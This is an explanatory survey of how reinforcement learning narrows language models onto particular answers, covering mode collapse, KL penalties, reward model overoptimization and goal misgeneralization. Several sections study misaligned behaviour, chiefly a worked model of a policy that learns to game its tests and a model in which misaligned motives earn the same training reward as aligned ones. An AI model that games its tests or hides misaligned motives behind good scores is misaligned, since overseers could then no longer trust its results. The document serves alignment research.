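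Sampling noise also affects how much separate runs differ. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, simulated many runs that started with two equally good actions being equally likely. The runs ended widely spread between the two. The spread was smaller with larger groups and a lower learning rate, because the updates were then closer to the exact gradient. Training settings unrelated to the reward can therefore change how much the runs differ.

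The structure of the task can also give one answer a lead. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Choosing among the paths at random would reach the first endpoint five times as often. GRPO reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end nearly all of its attempts went to the one with 35 paths, even with an added bonus for variety. In a language model, an answer that can be worded in many ways may have a similar advantage over an equally good answer with only one natural wording.

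Each run therefore narrows to one answer, but whether separate runs end on the same answer depends on the starting policy. If that policy is clearly more likely to answer "apple" than "pear", most runs will end on "apple", even though both answers earn the same reward. If it is about equally likely to give either answer, some runs will end on "apple" and others on "pear".

### Two motives with the same reward

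The same mathematics applies if the alternatives are motives instead of answers. Geodesic's model includes three "cognitive patterns". Ineffective cognition usually fails the task. Aligned cognition usually completes it and would also behave well off-distribution. Misaligned cognition completes it just as often in training but behaves badly off-distribution. The policy has one logit per pattern, and a randomly drawn pattern determines its behavior in each episode.

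The effective reward of a pattern of cognition is the average reward of the actions it leads to. In training, aligned and misaligned cognition lead to the same actions with the same probabilities, so their effective rewards are equal. Ineffective cognition has a lower effective reward. Aligned cognition corresponds to apple in the fruit example and misaligned cognition to pear, so whichever starts out more common gains on the other.

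The numbers from the table also apply here if ineffective cognition always fails and aligned and misaligned cognition always succeed. Training a policy that starts 12% aligned and 8% misaligned to an expected reward of 0.99 makes it 89% aligned and 10% misaligned. Swapping the starting shares swaps the final ones. Both runs have the same reward at every step, so nobody could tell them apart by their training scores. In Geodesic's simulations, three runs with different starting mixtures were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that started with more aligned than misaligned cognition generalized well.

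The model makes the strong assumption that motives are separate and that training can make each one more or less common on its own. A real network may act from several motives at once, and a single update may strengthen all of them. The model also has only one task, whereas real training covers many, some of which might distinguish the two motives. Geodesic presents the model as an aid to intuition, not as proof about language models. One experiment it proposes would first train a language model to show a harmless habit, such as calling software bugs goblins, in a known share of its answers, and then run reinforcement learning with a reward that ignores the habit. If Geodesic's model is right, the habit should spread when it starts out common and fade when it starts out rare.

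### Fewer ways of being right

The usual evidence for collapse in language models is a comparison of Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. If a model concentrates on a few approaches, Pass@1 can rise while Pass@K stalls or falls, because extra attempts mostly repeat them.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 8,000 problems, mainly with GRPO and its variants, and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.0% to 71.8% when the model gave one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. But its Pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. This is a small difference of about nine problems, and each method had only one training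 run. In the 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO left Pass@64 almost unchanged, while a variant called GTPO lowered it from 92.8% to 85.6%.

Pass@K is also a poor measure of variety because it rises with accuracy, as does the number of different correct answers in a sample. In the fruit example, the expected number of different fruits in eight answers rises from 1.13 at the start to 1.59 when the expected reward reaches 0.99. It rises only because fewer answers are wrong. Over the same period, apple's share of the correct answers grows from 60% to 89%.

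d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, propose a measure that separates the two. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, then pairwise correct-mode diversity is

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

This is the chance that two correct answers drawn at random use different solutions. In the fruit example, it falls from 0.48 to 0.19. To measure it in language models, the researchers built ModeBench, a set of tasks with many correct solutions, including coloring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, and writing Python code. The program that checks an answer also identifies which solution the answer uses, so rewording an answer doesn't count as a new solution.

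The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was trained with three reinforcement learning methods on five types of task, five times per combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations, most sharply in Python. The model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. This experiment is better evidence than the Pass@K comparison because it covers several seeds and measures the solutions directly.

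Large commercial models were even more repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July 2026, answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were correct, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. On Python problems with several hundred valid solutions, about 500 attempts produced between one and four of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven such models, and all gave highly concentrated answers. But they couldn't compare these models with earlier checkpoints of the same models, so the results don't show how much of the repetition comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the training before it.

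Yu and colleagues found much milder narrowing. They grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, a count that gives little weight to rare ones. In the usable results, the trained models retained between 83.7% and 99.9% of the original number, so the smallest loss was negligible. Training lasted for only one pass through the data, which may have been too short to cause more narrowing. The two studies also define a solution differently, and Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

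Their results also show why a fall in entropy is not in itself evidence of mode collapse. Total entropy includes variation among wrong answers and among wordings of one solution. A model can become almost certain of each word in a solution and still use different solutions. GTPO drove next-token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 3-billion-parameter model retained 83.7% of its strategies.

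There is less evidence on whether separate runs choose the same solution. In one ModeBench problem with six valid colorings, d'Aliberti and colleagues pooled answers from four matched runs of the same model, and a single coloring came to dominate the pool. The runs must therefore have largely agreed, as expected if the starting policy already favored that coloring, but this is only one illustrative problem. Different models collapsed onto different answers, so two models' combined answers covered more solutions than either model's alone.

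### Rewards by coin toss

In an extreme case of equal reward, a coin toss decides which answers to reinforce, so every answer has the same expected reward, right or wrong. Then r_i equals J for every answer, and the exact gradient is zero. Any lasting change must come from chance in the sampling, together with how the learning algorithm and the starting model respond to it.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in this way for 500 steps. They then tested the results on newly generated grade-school arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorized. From an early midtraining checkpoint that scored 13.5%, four of eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. The average gain over all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four ended on average within about six points of where they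 started. All eight runs used the same recipe and equally uninformative rewards, but the resulting models differed widely in accuracy.

This split was not typical of every checkpoint. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. At the end of pretraining, random rewards added 4.3 points on average, while rewarding correct answers added 79.5.

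To isolate the effect of the starting model, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining initially scored 2.5%, and the midtraining checkpoint scored 13.5%. When both were trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the best of its 16 runs finished at 9.5%, while the best of the later checkpoint's 16 runs finished at 80.0%. The later checkpoint gained only 4.5 points on average, so most of its runs improved far less than its best one. Which runs improved most was a matter of chance, but the starting model limited how large that improvement could be.

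Mao and colleagues interpret the gains as the model learning to use abilities it already had, though they acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as producing an answer more reliably. Either way, random-reward training shows that sampling noise can make copies of one model behave very differently. But it is an imperfect stand-in for ordinary training on equal answers, because a reward for correctness would have corrected many of these differences.

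Training runs also vary under ordinary rewards. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained the open model Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. One version of the training rewarded only correct decisions, and another added a bonus for decisions that depended on the model's written reasoning. Three runs of the first version, each with a different seed, differed more from one another than the two versions did.

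They also found that reinforcement learning could not correct decisions the model got confidently wrong. If all eight sampled answers contain the same action, they earn the same reward and the update is zero. The correct action, like a rare fruit, was too rare to appear in the sample. The dynamics that discard equally good answers can therefore also prevent a model from finding a better one.

### When entropy rises instead

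The behavior of agents doesn't narrow steadily during training. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, trained language models on tasks with many steps, such as household chores in a text-based simulation and shopping on a simulated website. Entropy fell at first as the models learned the required format for their actions. It then rose sharply, fell again, and repeated the cycle. This happened with more than one model, task and learning algorithm.

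Their explanation is that the network represents successful and failed attempts very similarly because they share many steps. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely therefore also makes similar successful attempts less likely. Probability spreads to other behavior, and entropy rises. The sampled attempts then become more varied, so updates to one interfere less with the others, and the policy can concentrate on successful attempts again. This makes the attempts similar again, which leads to another rise in entropy.

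This contradicts an assumption of the fruit example, where each answer has its own logit and updating one logit leaves the others unchanged. It does not show that equally good solutions survive. During periods of high entropy, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product options that weren't on the page, and the reward often stalled or fell. Li and colleagues didn't count distinct successful strategies. A run might settle on a different one of the equal strategies after each rise in entropy. Testing this would require a measure like PCMD, taken at several points in the cycle.

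They also developed a remedy, an additional loss that trains the network to represent successful and failed attempts differently. With GRPO, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's success rate in the shopping task by about three percentage points. It also brought a Llama model whose training had collapsed to a success rate of 0% up to 79.69%. It improved performance by limiting the rises in entropy, which suggests that most of the additional variety was not useful.

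### Keeping equal answers in play

Adding an entropy bonus to the reward is the most obvious way to preserve variety, but it also encourages variety among wrong answers. If every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's own update is zero, so only the bonus changes the model, and it moves some probability to wrong answers. Lochab and colleagues tried four bonus strengths on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best raised average Pass@64 by only 0.19 points over GRPO.

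Their alternative, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), encourages variety only among correct answers. If Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is how that probability is divided among the correct answers, and u is an even division, then the objective for each prompt is

log Z − τ·KL(u‖q).

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalizes dividing probability unevenly among them, with τ setting the strength of the penalty. For any τ above zero, the best policy gives all the correct answers equal probability. In practice, UCPO gives rare correct answers more weight in the update. Suppose a group contains three apples and one pear, and the policy makes apple three times as likely as pear. GRPO gives apple 75% of the total push toward correct answers, while UCPO with τ = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, gives it 70%.

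Under the exact gradient of this objective, the log-odds of apple against pear change at the rate (q_1 − q_2)(1 − Z − τ). With τ = 0.2, the odds of apple against pear therefore keep rising until the policy is right 80% of the time. After that, the penalty starts to even them out, but by then a solution might already be too rare to appear in a sample.

On five sets of mathematics problems, UCPO improved average Pass@64 for all three models, with mixed effects on Pass@1:

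| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75% | 39.71% | 74.81% | 78.27% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38% | 47.62% | 79.69% | 83.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05% | 33.94% | 68.37% | 73.19% |

The largest headline gain over GRPO was 10 points on a 2024 competition, which is only three of its 30 problems. The average share of equations unique to one correct solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215, which is more direct evidence of variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested UCPO and several other methods on ModeBench with a much smaller model and found gains in some types of task but no consistent improvement.

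Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward itself, using a method called inverse probability scaling that divides each reward by that outcome's share of the group. In a group of eight answers with four apples and one pear, each apple earns 2 and the pear earns 8, so both fruits earn a total of 8. This removes the factor π_i that made the update larger for the likelier answer. The log-odds of apple over pear now change at the rate −2(π_1 − π_2). Starting from 12% apple and 8% pear, the first step moves them toward pear by 0.08 times the step size, whereas ordinary training moved them toward apple by 0.032 times the step size.

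The method ends with each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. That is ideal when all acceptable answers are equally good, but otherwise it reduces performance somewhat. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5, the worst answer still has a fifth of the probability, and the expected reward is 0.9 instead of 1.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark with a complete list of valid answers to each problem. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of valid answers that the trained model could produce from 16.0% to 43.9% on cause-and-effect problems, from 31.6% to 90.0% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 60.7% on logical rules. In a drug-design task, it produced 7,371 different high-scoring molecules in 10,000 attempts, compared with 5,695 for an established method. These improvements are larger than UCPO's, but they come from tasks where a program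 can easily check whether two answers are the same. The method also depends on estimating each outcome's frequency from a small group. With groups of four, it recovered only 17.6% of the valid answers to the cause-and-effect problems.

Neither reweighting method can reinforce a solution that is missing from the current sample. d'Aliberti and colleagues address this by storing one example of each correct solution to a training problem when the model first finds it. Training then repeatedly replays the stored examples with equal weight, however often the model now produces each solution. With a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters, the main version of their method, Re:Max, raised Pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and gave 1.9 times as many effective solutions.

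Giving the stored solutions equal weight seems to matter, as well as storing them. When the researchers replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, the model retained fewer, and the difference was clearest in three of the five types of task. Replay also helped when the researchers changed a task by removing an option, such as one of the colors. A set of eight answers from a model trained with replay was more likely to include one that still worked. However, replay can only preserve solutions that the model finds.

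If these methods worked perfectly, they would also make separate runs more alike, because every run would end with the same even mixture of answers regardless of which one led early. However, these methods all depend on telling one correct answer from another. A program can distinguish two colorings of a graph, but it will count two identical texts as a single solution, even if one comes from an assistant that cares about the user's welfare and the other from an assistant that seeks approval.

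## How small differences in reward become decisive

Exact ties in reward are rare outside tasks with a pass-or-fail check. When no program can check an answer, developers usually train a reward model to predict human or other judgments, and this model gives almost every answer a slightly different score. Even under a pass-or-fail check, two approaches earn different average rewards if one succeeds slightly more often. These small differences can have almost no effect early in training but still determine which behavior prevails later.

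### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. For one prompt, with y standing for a whole answer, the objective is

J_β(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_start(y)).

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_start(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_start(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

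J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only best policy.

Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π_start(a)/π_start(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the odds of a against b stay at their starting value for any β. If the reward for a is 0.05 higher than the reward for b and β is 0.01, the factor is e⁵, so the odds of a against b rise about 148-fold.

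In the fruit example, suppose that pear still earns 1 but apple now earns 0.95. The starting policy is the same as before, with 12% apple, 8% pear and 80% wrong answers, which earn 0. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| β | Odds of pear against apple multiply by | Pear | Apple | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 16% | 23% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 52% | 48% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 2.72 | 64% | 36% | under 0.01% |
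| 0.01 | 148 | 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Pear becomes more likely than apple when β falls below 0.05/log(1.5), or about 0.12. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected reward by only 0.02, but it nearly eliminates apple.

### How well the formula describes training

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to argue that the best solution to the usual objective is often a repetitive policy. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because π* gives every answer some probability if the starting policy does. The premise is true, but an answer with odds of 1 in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

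The formula worked well in a small simulation where one good answer earned a reward of 0.75 and a better but initially rarer one earned 1. From the starting probabilities, GX-Chen and colleagues calculated that the policy should switch from the first answer to the second at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

A language model with equally rewarded answers did not match the formula as well. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. According to the formula, the two numbers should keep their starting odds. But at several values of β, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. Any run that settled on 2 can't have reached π*, which never reverses the starting odds of equally rewarded answers.

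The likely reason is that a weak penalty barely resists the drift among equal answers described in the previous section. In the original fruit example, where both fruits earn 1, always answering "apple" instead of keeping the 60:40 mix raises the KL penalty by only about 0.005 at β = 0.01. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty merely opposes the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune it carefully. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several penalties on a controlled task with many correct answers, averaging results over five seeds. The common penalties either reduced accuracy or let the mix of correct answers drift from the starting mix. A penalty designed to preserve that mix did better on both measures.

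The formula also suggests a remedy. GX-Chen and colleagues give each good answer a bonus that exactly offsets its lower starting probability. With two tied fruits and β = 0.01, pear would need a bonus of only 0.004 to become as likely as apple. With this bonus, many runs of the test with 1 and 2 produced the two numbers about equally often. A reward difference too small for most developers to notice can therefore determine whether a policy stays varied.

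### Honest work at 0.8, gaming at 1.0

A difference in reward matters more when developers don't want the behavior that gets the higher reward. Geodesic considers a model that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly but can also game the test, which always works. Success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets 0, so honest work averages 0.8 and gaming averages 1.0.

Suppose the policy starts with 19% honest attempts, 1% gaming and 80% failures, and there is no KL penalty. Its expected reward is 0.162. By the same formula as in the fruit example, the logit of honest work rises at a rate of 0.19 × 0.638, or 0.121, and the logit of gaming rises at 0.01 × 0.838, or 0.008. The policy therefore learns honest work first, even though gaming earns a higher reward.

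The direction reverses once failures have nearly disappeared. If the policy games the test 1% of the time and otherwise works honestly, its expected reward is 0.802. Honest work earns slightly less than that average and gaming earns much more, so training makes gaming more common. The log-odds of gaming against honest work rise at the rate 2Δg(1 − g), where g is the share of gaming and Δ is the reward gap.

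Gaming grows very slowly while it is rare. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 2,700 steps to grow from 1% to half of all attempts, and about 25,000 steps to grow from 0.1%. Making gaming rarer at the start therefore delays it roughly in proportion but doesn't prevent it. Geodesic notes that exact-gradient training in this model always ends at the highest reward if it continues long enough.

Training on samples makes the timing less predictable. Geodesic found that some starting points led to honest work under the exact gradient but to gaming in some sampled runs, because the policy happened to try gaming early.

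A KL penalty can permanently prevent gaming from overtaking honest work, if training reaches π*. Here gaming becomes more common than honest work when β falls below 0.2/log(19), or about 0.07. With β = 0.1, the best policy is 72% honest and 28% gaming. With β = 0.01, the odds of gaming are about 485 million times higher than in the starting policy, and almost no honest work remains.

The example groups all tasks together. Both behaviors earn full reward on the 80% of tasks that the model can complete honestly, so the whole reward gap comes from the other 20%. A model that can recognize those tasks might learn to game only them. If it becomes able to complete them honestly too, the gap disappears, though gaming may already be a habit by then.

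### "Equally rewarded" depends on the pressure

A policy that always works honestly and one that always games the test are both in the near-optimal set at a tolerance of 0.25, but only the second is at a tolerance of 0.1. Training for more steps changes neither set, but it gives a small difference in reward more time to take effect. With a gap of 0.01 instead of 0.2, gaming would take 20 times as long to grow from 1% to 50%, and someone who inspected the policy before then might reasonably conclude that the two behaviors were equally rewarded.

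With a KL penalty, two behaviors are effectively tied when the gap between their rewards is small relative to the penalty coefficient β. A gap of 0.1β changes their odds by about 11%, while a gap of 5β changes them 148-fold. Whether two behaviors count as equally rewarded therefore depends on how long training lasts or how strong the penalty is, as well as on how close their scores are.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

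The habit also spread to conversations in which this reward never applied. During training, goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI found many examples of the two words in data for later supervised fine-tuning, which probably strengthened the habit. The company did not publish the size of the reward difference, so we can't use this case to test the exponential formula. It does show that repeated training can turn an unintended preference in the reward into a visible habit.

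### Reward models that agree on test data

Reward models create many such differences by accident. Suppose two policies start from the same model and each reaches the optimum for its own reward model, r₁ or r₂. By the formula, the ratio of the probabilities they give an answer y is proportional to exp((r₁(y) − r₂(y))/β). Two reward models that agree closely can therefore produce very different policies if β is small.

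Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models differ by chance in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

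The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new answers. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers more than half the time on both the Reddit and assistant tasks. Reward models also rated the chosen answers higher when they shared a pretraining run with the model that chose them, and this difference did not disappear at larger sizes.

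As Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to summarize Reddit posts, the reward models' rankings of its outputs became less alike. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models from different pretraining runs. The policy had become closely fitted to the reward model used to train it, including quirks that came from that model's pretraining seed.

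The base model a reward model is built on also affects which answers it scores highest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word piece in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what is the greatest thing ever. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest. Across all ten, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower.

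Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' word probabilities, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on both bases with identical data. One-word answers are an artificial test, and a policy's longer answers might differ less. But the experiment shows that human preference data can leave a reward model's values partly undetermined, in which case pretraining determines the rest.

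### What ensembles fix

Combining reward models should help if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and combined their scores, for example by taking the mean or median. To test the ensembles on Reddit summaries, they picked the highest-scoring of 64 candidates and had a larger reward model compare it with the starting policy's summary. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five different runs. In reinforcement learning, ensembles from different pretraining runs also gave the best trade-off between reward and distance from the starting policy.

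But ensembles did not fix mistakes that all their members shared:

- The trained assistant put about half of its answers in list form. In the human preference data, only about 8% of answers were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the original post, although people had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
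- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy to answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the resulting policy approaches the best one for the average reward. If that average is biased, adding members only brings the policy closer to the wrong target, so separate training runs can become more alike without becoming better.

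### When more optimization makes the policy worse

The classic measurement of this problem is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from 2022. To avoid the cost of human judgments, the researchers treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or gold, standard. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. As they optimized a policy against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score approximately followed

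R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem, and a larger policy did not make it noticeably worse. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not raise the score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

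Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, the possible answers have normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, moving further from the starting policy can't improve the guarantee, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers. More data helps, but slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by less than 40%.

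They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They chose the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers or reweighted the samples by exp(r/β), which approximates π*. The best gold score rose roughly with √log M, in line with the theory, although for the smallest proxy a fit to log M was almost as good. They did not train policies, so the result describes the gold scores attainable with the proxy, not those that reinforcement learning reaches.

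In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a newer kind of reward, in which a language model (the judge) grades each answer against a list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions with a weaker judge and periodically had a stronger judge grade its answers to a different set of medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

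Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion steadily rewards a shortcut. On the science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18 and hardly changed the peak score. Late in training, the ordinary policy had collapsed into template-like answers, while the policies trained on random subsets of the criteria remained more varied. The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

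Developers can also collect new human judgments on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

### Which reward errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by whether they slow or speed up the rise of the true reward. An error that gives a bad answer the highest reward is harmful because training can end with the policy favoring that answer. A moderate reward for a bad answer can also do harm by drawing the policy toward it before the policy finds a good one. If the answer's reward is still below the policy's starting average, training makes that answer less likely, so the error is usually harmless unless the answer was the best one.

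Some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all others earned −1. When the mediocre answer started out much more likely, the policy concentrated on it and stalled. When the mediocre answer was wrongly given −1, the policy went directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks.

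The dynamics are the same as in Geodesic's example, with the roles reversed. Being stuck at a reward of 0.8 is bad if the answer that gets 1.0 is better, but good if getting 1.0 means gaming the test.

Shang and colleagues also treat a reward error as harmless if the starting policy almost never produces the affected answer. Their theorem guarantees this only for a limited training time, and the starting probability must be exponentially lower as that time grows. A reward of 1.0 for gaming is an error of this type. It makes little difference while gaming is rare, but with enough training it can determine the whole policy.

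The proofs assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple policy, so the researchers also trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared how well different measures of reward model accuracy predicted the policy's improvement. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually improved the prediction. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a reward model's score on test comparisons is still a poor predictor of the policy it will produce.

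Another experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow two instructions at once. One reward scheme gave partial credit of 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, the model could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward.

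## Whether the starting model's goals survive further training

When two goals earn the same reward, reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the one that the starting policy already acts on more often. Developers might therefore choose a model's goals by training them in before the stages that reward the model for completing tasks. This only works if the goals survive those later stages. In small maze-solving agents, early goals are very persistent. The results for language models conflict, with early training having anywhere from near-complete control over the final motive to almost no effect on it.

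### Agents whose reward fits two goals

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents reliably went to the gem. During training, "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had led to the same actions, so the reward couldn't favor either.

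*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training may produce such an agent whenever two substantially different objectives have the same optimal policies throughout training. The proof doesn't give the probability that this will happen, which researchers can estimate only by training many agents.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents. They shrank the mazes to five by five squares, which cut a training run from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes. In their first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed that set the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes and recorded which of two objects it reached first.

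Most of the agents stayed competent and went to a yellow gem rather than a red line, as in the original experiment, but several showed no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line and others went to the gem.

The split arises because the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and absent from the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line using either red or green. Against a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can see a yellow gem but not a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. About as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred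 the yellow gem to the red line.

The apparent preference for color over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of color channel. Neither of the two goals the designers had considered quite matched what the agents had learned.

A further 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested them on 11 pairs of objects and found some outliers. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in a single primary color. Each result rests on 1,000 mazes, so luck in testing can't explain differences this large, although a search through this many agents and tests is bound to find some oddities.

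Language models can misgeneralize in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward for correct answers was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by position.

### When an agent already has a goal

The maze agents above started from random weights. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on one goal and then on another. Each goal was an object in one of three colors (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 96 of them with two stages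 of training.

They tested the agents in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that never appeared as goals. To check whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object a score s and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.7% of the time. This figure excludes near-ties and averages over a larger collection of 298 agents, some of which trained with a decoy object in the maze. The coherence is surprising because the reward never required the agents to rank the objects they met in testing.

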